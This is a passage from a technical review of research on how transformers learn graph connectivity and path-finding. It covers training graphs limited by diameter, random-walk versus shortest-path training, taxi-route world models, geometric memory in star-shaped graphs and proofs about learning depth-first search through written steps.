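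After that, the outcome depends on the training graphs. If they are all within capacity, the algorithmic part can bring $\phi$ close to 1 for every connected pair. The second sum then nearly disappears, but the first remains because the heuristic part still raises the scores of unconnected pairs. Training therefore lowers $b$.

For pairs of nodes that are too far apart, the algorithmic part contributes zero however large $a$ becomes, so only the heuristic part can raise their scores. These pairs also carry a lot of weight, because the fraction in the second sum is 99 at $\phi = 0.01$, compared with about 0.01 at $\phi = 0.99$. A single missed connection can therefore outweigh many unconnected pairs. The network reduces its error by guessing from node degrees, even though this makes some other predictions worse.

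Small diameters remove the shortcut only if the training set also contains graphs with several separate pieces. In a graph that is all one piece, "connected" is the right answer for every pair, so the heuristic part never causes an error.

The theorem does not fully show that this explanation holds for the original experiment. It derives the decline of $b$ from the diameters only by also assuming that the first sum is larger than the second. Its clearest result about graphs beyond capacity is for graphs in one piece, but very few of the 20-node training graphs are in one piece, because on average four nodes have no edges. Most of the pressure towards the shortcut must therefore come from graphs with one long piece and several others, where either sum could be larger.

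### Training only on graphs within capacity

The theory suggests removing every training graph whose diameter is greater than $3^L$. Ye and colleagues first tried this with one-layer disentangled transformers, which have a capacity of 3, on graphs of eight nodes. They measured the algorithmic and heuristic parts as shares of the total size of the weights. With unrestricted training graphs, the heuristic share shrank after the early phase but did not disappear. When they removed graphs with a diameter above 3, the algorithmic share rose to nearly 100%.

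They then retrained the two-layer standard transformer on random 20-node graphs with a diameter of at most 9. This time it generalised to the pairs of ten-node chains. It also did better on the cliques than the network trained on unrestricted graphs.

This is the paper's most useful result because only the training graphs changed, while the network and the tests stayed the same. It shows that a standard transformer can learn a method that works on very different graphs, but might not, even when it is deep enough. It is weaker evidence about the mechanism, because Ye and colleagues measured the algorithmic and heuristic shares in disentangled transformers. The evidence for standard transformers is mainly that they behave as the theory predicts.

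The limit can also be too strict. In another experiment with one-layer networks, the team varied the greatest diameter allowed in training and tested the networks on pairs of separate chains:

- With a limit of 2, the networks learned to solve chains of length 2 but not of length 3.
- With a limit of 3, equal to the capacity, they gave the best overall results on both lengths.
- With a limit of 4, they struggled on both and relied more on degrees.

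So the training set should include graphs at the limit of what the network can handle. When Saparov and colleagues' network was trained only on shorter lookaheads, it likewise did not learn to handle lookaheads as long as its depth allowed.

Training on a few graphs beyond the network's capacity does little harm. Ye and colleagues mixed such graphs into the training data at different rates and found that the one-layer network still solved every pair of chains if the algorithmic part made up more than about 90% of the weights. Below that level, accuracy on individual pairs of nodes fell roughly in line with the algorithmic part's share of the weights.

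This tolerance makes the original failure a bit puzzling. The two-layer transformers were unreliable beyond nine edges but got almost every new random graph completely right, so graphs beyond their capacity can't have been very common in their training set. The heavy weight on missed connections may explain how a few such graphs could have a large effect, but the one-layer experiments suggest that networks can tolerate some of them.

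The failure of deeper networks is harder to explain. A three-layer network has a capacity of 27, and a graph with 20 nodes has a diameter of at most 19, so every training graph would be within its capacity. Ye and colleagues suggest that adding layers doesn't help because the training set has no graphs at the higher capacity limit. But in the one-layer experiment, networks trained only on graphs below their capacity still learned to solve graphs with diameters as large as those in training. The suggestion also doesn't explain why deeper networks would fail on cliques, where connected nodes are only one edge apart. Standard transformers may fit the training graphs in other ways that the simplified theory leaves out.

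### Training on wandering or on routes

Training examples can differ in their task as well as in the difficulty of their graphs. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) kept the grid size fixed and varied the task. One model learned from random walks with no destination, and another learned to write shortest routes.

Both models use the architecture of GPT-2 small, an older language model with 12 layers and 124 million parameters. The team trained each on a million examples from 4×4 grids without walls. Each example gives the nodes new random two-letter names, so the model has to work out the layout from the prompt. The prompt is a walk through the grid, written as alternating node names and directions, such as "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef".

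The random-walk model was trained to predict the next direction and node throughout 120-step walks. The shortest-path model was trained to read a walk that visits all 16 nodes exactly once, followed by a start and a goal, and write a shortest route between them. The team then trained a copy of the shortest-path model further on prompts with random walks of 10 to 50 steps.

| Model | Results like those in training | Results on larger grids | Does it need the earlier direction tokens? |
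|---|---|---|---|
| Random-walk | Over 96% of next steps valid after 30 steps | 98.3% of next steps on 5×5 grids | Not from layer 8 onwards |
| Shortest-path | 100% of routes | 3.6% of edge-to-edge routes on 5×5 grids | In all layers |
| Shortest-path, with further training | Over 97% of routes | 78% of edge-to-edge routes, 42.2% of all routes on 5×5 grids | In all layers |

After two or three steps, the random-walk model strongly favours the simple rule of undoing its last move, which is always allowed, and its accuracy is 100%. After about 11 steps this preference is much weaker and accuracy is down to 71%, apparently because the model has started to give weight to other moves before the walk has covered enough of the grid. Beyond 30 steps accuracy is above 96% again, and the preference for turning back gradually disappears.

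Baumgartner and colleagues attribute the recovery to an internal map. They trained linear probes to read each node's coordinates from its vector. The share of the variation in the coordinates that the probes explained ($R^2$) rose from 0.15 in layer 1 to about 0.93 in layer 8. The directions for the two coordinates were almost exactly at right angles, like the axes of an ordinary map.

To test when the model relies on this map, the researchers gave it walks around a closed loop and asked it to name the node where the walk started. They set the vectors of all earlier direction tokens to zero from a chosen layer onwards. For loops of 4 to 12 steps, accuracy was close to zero when they started in the early layers, but 100% when they started at layer 8 or later. By then the model must have stored the necessary information elsewhere, probably in the vectors of the nodes.

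Walks that go one step out and one step back need much less computation. Accuracy on these was already 100% when the researchers removed the directions at layer 2. Several heads in layer 1 attend to the node before the current one, which the model needs to know to undo a move.

The shortest-path models were more accurate when the researchers removed the direction tokens at later layers, but there was no layer after which the directions stopped mattering. The original shortest-path model also represented nodes on opposite sides of the grid's horizontal midline almost identically, so its map was at best incomplete.

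### What the grid comparison can show

The original shortest-path model is accurate only in a narrow range of cases. Its accuracy is 0% when the walk in the prompt is any length other than the one used in training. Its 3.6% score is for routes between opposite edges of a 5×5 grid, which require four moves in the same direction, one more than a 4×4 grid allows. On 5×5 grids in general, the model is right for 83% of goals one step away but for none seven steps away.

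Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that exploration encourages a general map, while training on routes encourages a narrower method. This is plausible, but the models they compare differ in several ways. The random-walk model never receives a goal, and it usually has more than one valid next step. Its 98.3% on larger grids is therefore not comparable with the shortest-path model's 3.6%. The random-walk model also trained on every step of its walks, while the shortest-path models trained only on the final route.

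The prompts also differ. The shortest-path model always received walks of the same length, so the start and goal always appeared at the same positions in the prompt. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position, as does the maze model Stan, which failed when longer prompts moved tokens to unfamiliar positions. The fixed positions could explain the 0% scores even if the models represent the grid in the same way. They would also explain why accuracy rose above 97% after further training on walks of varying length, even though the model still depended on the direction tokens in every layer.

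Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that they observed the shortest-path model's failures but did not explain the mechanism behind them. A fairer comparison would give both models the same walks and change only the task. The researchers could also train a shortest-path model on random walks from the start instead of adding them later.

Even the random-walk model's map is not evidence of search, because the grids have no walls. A model that represents the coordinates of the start and the goal can find a shortest route by subtracting one from the other, without checking whether a branch is a dead end.

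### Too easy and too hard

Saparov and colleagues needed longer lookaheads in training, while Ye and colleagues had to remove the graphs with the largest diameters. These findings are compatible if a graph's difficulty depends on the network's depth. Saparov and colleagues' balanced graphs were harder than the naïve ones, but six layers of path merging could still solve them.

| Training graphs | What a simple rule gets wrong | What a general method could correct | Likely result |
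|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly very easy | Very little | Very little | A shortcut, or a method with a short reach |
| Up to the network's limit | Many cases | All of them | A general method |
| Many beyond the limit | Many cases | Only those within reach | A general method mixed with a shortcut |

When most training graphs are very easy, a simple rule leaves little error for training to correct, so the network tends to keep it. On the naïve graphs, a network that looks only a few edges ahead is almost always right. The Clever Hans rule also leaves little error on path-star graphs. The shortest-path model of Baumgartner and colleagues may be another example, since every walk in its training had the same length and a method that worked only for that length was enough.

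Graphs beyond the network's limit cause a different problem. No method the network can carry out would get them all right, so the shortcut of guessing from degrees, though it makes many mistakes, is the best way to reduce the remaining error. The network then keeps guessing on graphs where it could have computed the answer.

This account fits the results, but no one has tested all of it in a single standard transformer. The closest test is the one-layer experiment with diameter limits of 2, 3 and 4, but it used a simplified network and graphs of only eight nodes. The limits are also calculated differently, one from lookahead and the other from diameter, and a graph with a large diameter can still have a short lookahead.

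A graph's structure, as well as the distances between its nodes, affects how hard it is to learn. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov (2025) trained four-layer transformers to say whether one node can reach another in a fixed graph that never appears in the prompt. The transformers did well on two-dimensional grids, where comparing two sets of coordinates gives the answer, but had trouble with graphs made of many separate chains. Making the chains longer helped more than making the transformers larger, even though longer chains increased the distances between nodes.

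## What does a model learn when it always sees the same graph?

Like Roy and Saparov, several other groups have trained networks on a single fixed graph that never appears in the prompt. Their networks learn the graph mostly from example routes.

Researchers can test a network that reads an edge list on graphs it has never seen, but this test would be pointless for a network that has stored a single graph, because nothing in its input describes the new edges. For that network, a new problem is a start and goal that never occurred together in training, a detour away from the route the network would have produced, or a change to one of the edges.

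### Adding two stored tables

In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through directed graphs of 100 to 500 nodes. Each training sequence gives the start, the goal and then a full route. A simple program could solve this task with two tables. The adjacency table records which nodes have an edge from the current node, and the reachability table records which nodes can reach the goal. At each step, the program picks any node that meets both conditions. Wang and colleagues proved that a transformer with one layer and one attention head can do the same if its vectors have about as many numbers as the graph has nodes.

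Training produces a weaker version of the second table. In the simplified one-layer network that they analysed, the probability of moving to node $k$ from node $i$ with the goal $t$ is

$$P(k \mid i, t) = \frac{\exp(M_{ik} + V_{tk})}{\sum_{l} \exp(M_{il} + V_{tl})}$$

where $M$ and $V$ are learned tables. Each update changes $M_{ik}$ according to the difference between how often the step from $i$ to $k$ occurs in the training routes and how often the network predicts it. If the step never occurs, every update lowers the entry. The same happens to $V_{tk}$ if $k$ is never the next node on a training route to $t$. So $V$ records only the nodes that training routes to $t$ have moved to, and leaves out other nodes that could also reach $t$. It leaves out the start of a route too, because the start is never the next step.

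In this example, the graph has five nodes and the edges A→B, A→E, B→C and C→D. The training routes are A→B→C, C→D and A→E. The table shows the idealised scores for the first step from A, with 1 for each recorded fact.

| Possible next node | Edge from A | On record for goal C | Total for goal C | On record for goal D | Total for goal D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
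| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

From A, with C as the goal, the network correctly moves to B. With D as the goal, three nodes tie for the next step: B, which is correct; E, which is a dead end; and D itself, which has no edge from A. The training routes show that A leads to C and that C leads to D, but the network doesn't combine these facts to work out that A leads to D.

The network can still handle some pairs of start and goal that it never trained on. Suppose the graph had a sixth node, F, with an edge to B, and the training set included the route F, B, C, D. The network could learn from this route that B leads to D, and could then go from A to D without having trained on that pair.

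The trained transformers behaved much as this analysis predicts. In the more accurate one-layer networks, nearly all the attention went to the goal, and the table for the current node closely matched the real edges. The table for the goal gave high values to reachable pairs that appeared in training but gave other reachable pairs about the same values as unreachable ones. Accuracy was usually much lower on routes that required joining several training segments, even with six layers and six heads.

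Wang and colleagues also tested their account on Blocksworld, a planning benchmark about rearranging stacks of blocks. They used the 73 possible arrangements of four blocks as nodes. Accuracy on new pairs was close to 100%, but none of the test pairs required joining segments, so they didn't test the weakness.

They describe the weakness as a fundamental limitation of current transformers, which is a broader claim than their theorem supports. A proof in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) shows that if a combination of current node and goal never occurs in training, the loss does not constrain the network's prediction for it. The simplified network gets such combinations wrong because it has to build its prediction from two separate tables, but a different network could get them right without increasing the training loss. According to *Understanding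 and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025), changing the training objective so that the network predicts two tokens ahead helps it learn that one node is reachable from another even when no single training route shows this, at some risk of recording false edges.

### Learning Manhattan from taxi directions

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a much larger graph, a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives a taxi ride's origin and destination, followed by moves such as "N" or "SW". The moves don't name the intersections, so the model also has to keep track of where the taxi is.

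The team made three training sets: the shortest route for each ride, the shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths (to imitate traffic), and random walks. On new pairs of origin and destination, all three networks produced valid routes at least 96% of the time. The network trained on shortest paths found the shortest route in 97% of cases.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because many of the test rides were probably not entirely new. No pair of origin and destination appeared in both the training set and the test set, but a test ride could still be the last part of a longer training ride. The shortest-path training set has 120 million tokens, and there are only about 21 million possible combinations of current intersection and destination.

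The networks' predicted next moves were legal nearly 100% of the time. Vafa and colleagues argue that this is a weak test of a map, since many intersections allow the same moves, and they propose two others:

- The compression test takes two different routes that lead to the same intersection, with the same destination. Whatever is possible after one is also possible after the other. The team sampled 30 continuations after the first route and checked whether the network gave every move in them a probability above 1% after the second. A single exception counts as a failure.
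- The distinction test takes two different situations and looks for continuations that are legal in one but not in the other. Recall is the share of these real differences that the network's probabilities reflect. Precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are real.

They also tested detours by replacing some of the network's moves with random legal ones. The next table gives the results.

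| Training routes | Training tokens | Compression | Distinction: precision / recall | Valid routes, 1% of moves replaced | 10% replaced | 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 120 million | 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.20 | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 1.7 billion | 0.05 | 0.37 / 0.24 | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 4.7 billion | 0.50 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

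The shortest-path network is fragile. Its training sequences average about 40 tokens, so replacing 1% of moves affects roughly one ride in three, and about the same share of rides fail. A single forced turn may often be enough to make a ride fail. But a wrong turn also takes the network outside its training data, since the moves so far no longer belong to a shortest path, so the failure doesn't necessarily mean that the network learned the wrong streets.

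The variety of its training routes seems to explain the random-walk network's advantage better than its size or amount of training data. It has 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 89 million for the shortest-path network, and had far more training data. But the network trained on routes with traffic is equally large and had 14 times as much data as the shortest-path network, and it did no better than the shortest-path network. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello, where a network trained on randomly generated games scored 0.98 on compression and one trained on tournament games scored 0.00.

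Even the random-walk network fails the compression test half the time, although it scores 100% when the continuations are only one move long. The team used it to generate 6,400 routes, then reconstructed a map that could produce them. The reconstruction algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a false one whenever a route contained an impossible move. This map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. As a control, the team added random mistakes to valid routes at the same rate as the network's errors, which gave a map much closer to the real one. They concluded that their networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

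### A good map that the network sometimes misreads

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the same random-walk network and reached a different conclusion. For each intersection, they averaged the network's activations over rides passing through it and subtracted the overall average. They could use the resulting vectors to identify the taxi's current location at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

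To test whether the network uses this information, they chose pairs of intersections that are both one move from the destination but require different moves to reach it. While the taxi was at one intersection, they subtracted that intersection's vector and added the other's. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then made the correct move for the other intersection. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8% of cases when they used a random intersection's vector instead.

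The network also stores most of the streets. When the researchers inserted an intersection's vector and then gave the network a move, the vector for the correct next intersection grew the most for 76.6% of the streets tested and was among the five that grew the most for 93.3%.

The network combines this map with a representation of the direction from the taxi to the destination, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. The current intersection's vector raises the scores of legal moves, and the compass raises the scores of moves towards the goal. When the researchers removed the compass, the taxi still made legal moves but rarely reached distant destinations. When they set the compass to a direction of their choice, the taxi followed that direction over 12 moves with a median error of 18 degrees.

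A network with such a map can still make illegal moves because it has to fit more than 4,500 intersections into vectors of 1,600 numbers, so the vectors for different intersections overlap. If the signal for the true location weakens, another intersection's vector can become the most active, and the network may then choose a move that is legal there but not at the true location. This confusion often does no harm, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar vectors.

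The signal is weakest when the taxi has made many moves but still has far to go, which rarely happens in training. Training rides start about 9 moves from their destination, while the start and destination pairs used to reconstruct the map were typically 32 moves apart. In a rerun with such pairs, 8.5% of rides included an illegal move.

Beckmann and colleagues explain the compression failures in the same way. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, the activations after both routes represented the correct intersection, yet 94 of the pairs failed the test. The network went wrong only after the continuations began, on long rides of a kind it had rarely trained on.

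Adding the correct intersection's vector after every move repaired some of the failures. It raised the share of rides without illegal moves from 91.5% to 97.3%, the success rate under detours from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score from 0.524 to 0.691. This supports the explanation that the model fails because it loses track of its location, but more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed, so that is probably not the only problem.

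The rescue also doesn't extend to the networks trained on shortest paths:

| Measure | Shortest paths | Shortest paths with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Next intersection correctly read from activations | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersection vectors that give exactly the legal moves | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
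| Error when steering with the goal compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |

These networks have a usable sense of direction but a poor map of the streets, so the original verdict seems fair for them. Vafa and colleagues had reported that a linear probe could read the current intersection from the shortest-path network in 91% of cases. That figure is an average over positions in test rides, while the other counts intersections that pass a threshold. The two conflict less than they seem to, because the probe could do well by being right at the busiest intersections.

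The architecture and the training objective also affect the results. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that adding layers greatly improves results on the taxi task, while making the vectors longer barely helps. It also trains the network to predict its own next internal state. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison of networks with the same 48-layer design, this extra objective raised the accuracy of reading the next intersection from 81.9% to 94.8%, but success under detours hardly changed. For shortest-path data, *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several tokens ahead improves compression scores.

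### A star-shaped graph in the weights

Next-token training fails on the path-star graph when the graph is in the prompt, even with only two chains. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) had transformers memorise a single, very large path-star graph rather than read it from the prompt. Some training examples were individual edges, which together covered the whole graph. The others gave the end of a chain as the prompt and the path to it from the centre as the answer. These path examples covered 75% of the chains. The transformers were tested on the remaining chains, which they had seen only as separate edges.

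The networks predicted the first node on unseen chains with up to 100% accuracy, on graphs with as many as 50,000 nodes. They did so even when trained only on edges and first nodes. When the graph is given in the prompt instead, a network trained only on the first node does no better than chance.

If the weights held nothing but a list of edges, this success would be hard to explain. A common account of how networks store facts gives every node an arbitrary vector $\Phi$ and puts the edges in a separate matrix:

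$$\text{score}(u, v) = \Phi(u)^{\top} W\, \Phi(v), \qquad W = \sum_{(a,b) \in E} \Phi(a)\,\Phi(b)^{\top}$$

Because the vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, the score is high only if an edge joins $u$ and $v$. In the earlier example, the goal 69 would match only its neighbour, 12, so all five neighbours of the centre would score about zero. The network would again need three lookups in a row to find the right one, 88, and this should be very hard to learn from the final answer alone. The chains in these experiments were even longer, with 6 to 10 steps.

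Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that the network instead stores the graph in the vectors themselves, so that roughly

$$\text{score}(u, v) = \Phi(u) \cdot \Phi(v)$$

is high for nodes on the same chain, whether or not an edge joins them. They call this geometric memory. The network can then find the first step with a single comparison, by choosing the neighbour of the centre whose vector best matches the goal's.

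One can calculate an ideal version for the example with five chains, using eigenvectors like those in Spectral Line Navigation, but for nodes instead of edges. The four eigenvectors for the Laplacian's smallest non-zero eigenvalue put the centre at the origin and each chain on its own straight line outwards. The cosine similarity is then 1 between any two nodes on the same chain and −0.25 between nodes on different chains. The goal 69 therefore matches 88 perfectly and none of the other four neighbours, and would do so even if the chains were a hundred nodes long.

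The trained transformers only approximated this arrangement, but the vectors for the first and last nodes of a chain were clearly more similar to each other than to those of other chains. The pattern appeared even in networks trained only on individual edges. After further training on first nodes, these networks also did well on unseen chains. When the team froze the vectors at their initial values, the networks failed at path-finding. This suggests that the arrangement is necessary, although freezing the vectors also makes a network less flexible in general.

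It is unclear why training produces this arrangement, as the paper's title states. The networks are large enough to store the edges as a list instead. On small graphs, the list forms after about two training steps, while the geometry takes about a hundred. For sparse graphs such as this one, the geometry isn't much more compact than the list.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues have a partial explanation. They trained a model made up only of node vectors and their products on individual edges. Even when each vector had more dimensions than the graph had nodes, training kept mainly the few eigenvectors that describe the graph's large-scale shape. But this model can't store a separate list of edges, so it doesn't explain why a transformer, which can store one, still develops the geometry. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) develops a related theory for facts about people and things,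 in which a subject's vector combines the vectors of its attributes.

### Can stored routes be joined or not?

Wang and colleagues found that transformers don't learn that one node can be reached from another if this requires joining routes, while Noroozizadeh and colleagues' networks connected the two ends of a chain from separate edges. This is partly because Wang and colleagues' simplified network gives every node a fixed vector at right angles to all the others, which rules out geometric memory. Networks with frozen vectors also failed in Noroozizadeh and colleagues' study.

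This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues' full transformers could change their node vectors and still had trouble. The reason may be that their training routes run only in the direction of the edges, whereas Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained on each edge in both directions and found this essential on large graphs. The shape of the graph probably matters too. On a path-star graph, the neighbour closest to the goal is always the right choice. In a directed graph, a node can be close to the goal and have no route to it, and the product $\Phi(u) \cdot \Phi(v)$ can't represent a one-way connection by itself because it is the same in both directions. Training Wang and colleagues' transformers on edges in both directions would be a simple test.

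Wang and colleagues' analysis also bears on Khona and colleagues' one-layer network, where the score from the goal could reflect either distance or a record of training routes. Testing the network on pairs of nodes that are close together but never appeared on the same training route would distinguish between the two explanations.

The taxi network has elements of both. Its intersection vectors encode streets and legal moves, and a linear readout predicts their latitude and longitude almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.988). The geometry is less surprising here than on the path-star graph, because every move in the training data is a compass direction.

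None of these mechanisms is search as defined earlier, since the network picks each step by comparing stored information instead of following edges to the goal. That is also why a stored graph can be easier than a prompted one:

| | Graph in the prompt | Graph in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| What a node's embedding can contain | Nothing about the current graph, if the names are shuffled | The node's edges and its rough place in the graph |
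| How the network can find the first step | Trace edges or compute distances within the forward pass | Compare stored vectors |
| New graph | Possible | Requires new training |
| Changed edge | Requires a different prompt | Requires different weights |

The last row is the least explored, because none of these studies changed an edge after training. If the network stored its edges as a list, closing a street would mean changing one entry. Geometric memory would require wider changes. For example, removing the edge between 31 and 12 in the star-shaped graph would cut 69 off from 88, so the network would have to move the vectors of several nodes besides 31 and 12. Noroozizadeh and colleagues expect this to make it harder to edit or remove what a network has memorised.

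## Does writing out the steps make search learnable?

In most of the experiments so far, every node a network wrote had to belong to the final route, so the network had to choose each node within a single forward pass. A network can also write intermediate steps, including wrong turns, before it reaches the goal. This is similar to a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Each new token takes another forward pass, which can use everything the model has written so far, so the number of layers no longer limits how many edges the model can follow in total.

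### From one forward pass to many

Depth-first search suits this way of working. It follows one branch until it reaches a dead end, then goes back and tries another. At each step it moves to an unvisited child of the current node, or returns to the previous node if there is none.

Take the six-edge graph from earlier, with the edges A→B, A→C, B→D, B→E, C→F and F→G. If the start is A, the goal is G and the search happens to try B first, it writes

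A, B, D, B, E, B, A, C, F, G

The search takes nine moves to find a three-edge route, but no move requires looking more than one edge ahead. The model doesn't need to choose C on its first try at A, because it can recover from choosing B.

Some of the earlier findings about internal mechanisms still apply when the model writes out its steps. Deduction heads and all-node path merging can still reach only so far in each forward pass, but this no longer limits the length of the routes a model can find. Register tokens become less important because the written trace stores the intermediate results. The model still has to bring the two nodes of each edge together in one place and look up an edge by one of its nodes. It also has to keep track of which nodes it has visited, which a network that climbs a tree never has to do. The search now takes place across the whole trace, where a person can read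 it, and each forward pass does only a small part of it.

### Learning the next step of a search

Saparov and colleagues tested whether writing out the steps makes search easier to learn. They stopped depth-first searches at random points, gave a network the graph and the nodes visited so far, and trained it to predict the next node to visit. Any node that a depth-first search could visit next counted as correct.

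The paper's traces leave out the steps back to earlier nodes. In its example, the edges are 4→1, 8→3, 3→6, 8→4 and 2→3, the start is 8 and the goal is 6. After visiting 8, 4 and 1, the search is at a dead end, and 4 has no other children, so the next node in the trace is 3, the other child of 8. On the six-edge graph, the trace would be A, B, D, E, C, F, G. To get from E to C, the network has to work out in a single forward pass that B has no untried children but A does.

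The team made all the distances the network had to go back equally common in training. A three-layer network learned the task at every graph size they tested, which suggests that the number of layers doesn't have to grow with the graph. But larger graphs were harder to learn. On graphs of up to 35 nodes, larger networks learned from fewer examples but needed more computation overall. This is slightly better than the result on the original task, where network size had no clear effect on the number of examples needed. The published curves show the best of 15 runs, so a typical run would look worse.

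When Saparov and colleagues inserted random amounts of padding between the visited nodes, a seven-layer network backtracked over long distances more reliably. This may be because the padding keeps the network from tying its method to fixed positions in the prompt. The padding did not make larger graphs easier to learn.

Their other test, selection-inference, splits each step of the search in two. The network first selects a visited node that has an unvisited child, then outputs one of that node's unvisited children. In the example above, the correct outputs are 8 and then 3. Four-layer networks also had more trouble with this task as the graphs grew, and larger networks did not learn it more easily on graphs of up to 45 nodes. The networks were good at selecting a node but poor at finding an unvisited child when the graph was large. This is surprising, because selecting a node requires checking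 the children of many nodes, while finding a child only involves the edges of one.

In both tests the network predicts one step after a correct history, so the results don't show how well it would run a whole search, where small errors could add up.

### Writing the path backwards first

Other researchers have proved that training can produce networks that find paths in this way. In *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, Tong Yang and colleagues study Brinkmann and colleagues' tree task with a one-layer network that can write as many steps as it needs.

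One attention head is enough to write out the path from the goal up to the root. It does the same lookup as a deduction head, but once per token instead of once per layer. On the six-edge graph, it starts from G and writes F, C and A.

In the proof, the head gives a matching edge a score of $\alpha$ and everything else a score of 0. If $m$ other positions don't match, the weight on the correct edge is

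$$\frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha} + m}$$

For the first step on the six-edge graph, $m$ is 7, because the prompt has five other edges and separate entries for the root and the goal. The correct edge gets about 51% of the attention if $\alpha$ is 2, and 99.97% if $\alpha$ is 10. Tong Yang and colleagues prove that gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, leads to this kind of solution and that the solution works on new trees.

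The path from the root down to the goal is harder to find because the edges at A don't show whether to take B or C. The network therefore writes the path backward from the goal, then reverses it. Once it has written F, C and A, it can find the first step, C, by looking just before A.

This takes two heads. One finds the next node, first by climbing the tree and later by following the written path in reverse. The other tracks the current stage and triggers the switch to the next when the path reaches the root. This network uses extra tokens where Brinkmann and colleagues' network used extra layers.

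The result covers only part of what search requires, because a network that climbs a tree never reaches a dead end. The input format also makes the task easier by representing each edge as a single vector that already contains both of its nodes.

### Two layers for depth-first search

Ma and Sojoudi remove both simplifications in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*. Their directed graphs can contain loops and dead ends, and the two nodes of an edge are separate tokens.

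When the start and end of each edge are separate tokens, one layer is no longer practical. To find a child of the current node, the network needs the end of an edge that starts there, but before the first layer the token for the end contains no information about the start. A single layer would therefore have to bring information about every edge to the last position at once. Ma and Sojoudi prove that this requires the product of the number of heads, the vector width and the number of bits per entry to grow at least in proportion to the number of edges, which is proportional to $N^2$ in a dense graph with $N$ nodes.

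With two layers, $N \log N$ is enough. For 100 nodes, $N^2$ is 10,000 and $N \log N$ is about 660, although the proofs determine both only up to constant factors. These quantities describe how much information a layer can deliver to one position. The total number of weights still grows as $N^2$ in both cases.

The first layer copies the start of each edge to the position of its end. The second layer has a forward head and a backtracking head:

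- The forward head gives each child of the current node a score of $c_1$. It subtracts the same amount for every time a node appears in the trace, so only unvisited children keep a positive score.
- The backtracking head reads the moves into and out of the current node. A finished visit to a child consists of one move out and one move back, which cancel. This leaves the move that first led to the current node, and the head gives the node it came from a score of $c_2$.

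Because $c_1$ is larger than $c_2$, the network backtracks only when the current node has no unvisited children. The table shows each visit to B during the search on the six-edge graph, with $c_1 = 2$ and $c_2 = 1$.

| Trace so far | Score of D | Score of E | Score of A | Next node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 2 | 2 | 1 | D or E |
| A, B, D, B | 0 | 2 | 1 | E |
| A, B, D, B, E, B | 0 | 0 | 1 | A |

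Dutta, Chakrabarty and Das (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree*, also construct transformers with at most two layers and two heads that run depth-first search and Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest paths when edges have different lengths. These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

More layers let the network look further ahead before each written move. Ma and Sojoudi's construction looks $L = 1 + 2^{k-3}$ edges ahead with $k \geq 3$ layers. If the goal is at most $L - 1$ edges from any unvisited child, the network moves to such a child. Otherwise it follows the ordinary depth-first rule. With three layers, $L$ is 2, and neither B nor C is within one edge of G, so the search may still go to B. With four layers, $L$ is 3, and C is two edges from G, so the network writes A, C, F, G without a wrong turn.

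In this example, one extra layer saves up to six written moves. The savings aren't guaranteed on every graph, since the goal may be beyond the network's reach for most of the search, and the route may not be the shortest.

The proof about training covers only the two-layer network. All the training examples use the same small graph with its nodes renamed in every possible way. In this graph, a short chain leads to a node whose children are all dead ends, and the training trace visits each child in turn, returning to the parent each time. The goal has no edges, so every training search fails. Ma and Sojoudi prove that the network still learns to choose valid moves on every directed graph with the same number of nodes.

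A test of this with 16 nodes used 64,325 search states from 300 random graphs. The network learned most states quickly, but some took about 500 times as long. In these slow states, the current node had an edge straight back to the node the search came from. The training graph contains no such pair of edges, so the network had to get these cases right without being trained on them.

### Why the proofs and the difficulties are compatible

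The networks in these proofs have much less to learn than Saparov and colleagues' networks did, which partly reconciles the proofs with the trouble those networks had on larger graphs. In Ma and Sojoudi's analysis, the first layer already copies the start of each edge, and the second layer's output weights already have the right form. The network only has to learn which positions the two heads should match. Saparov and colleagues' networks had to learn all of these parts together.

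The second layer in the proof also uses linear attention, which multiplies the contents of each position by its raw score. An ordinary head's attention weights sum to one, so each position contributes less when more of them match. With linear attention, a move out and a move back cancel almost exactly, however long the trace is. Ma and Sojoudi also start some of the model's weights slightly higher than others, because the backtracking head may never begin to learn if they all start equal.

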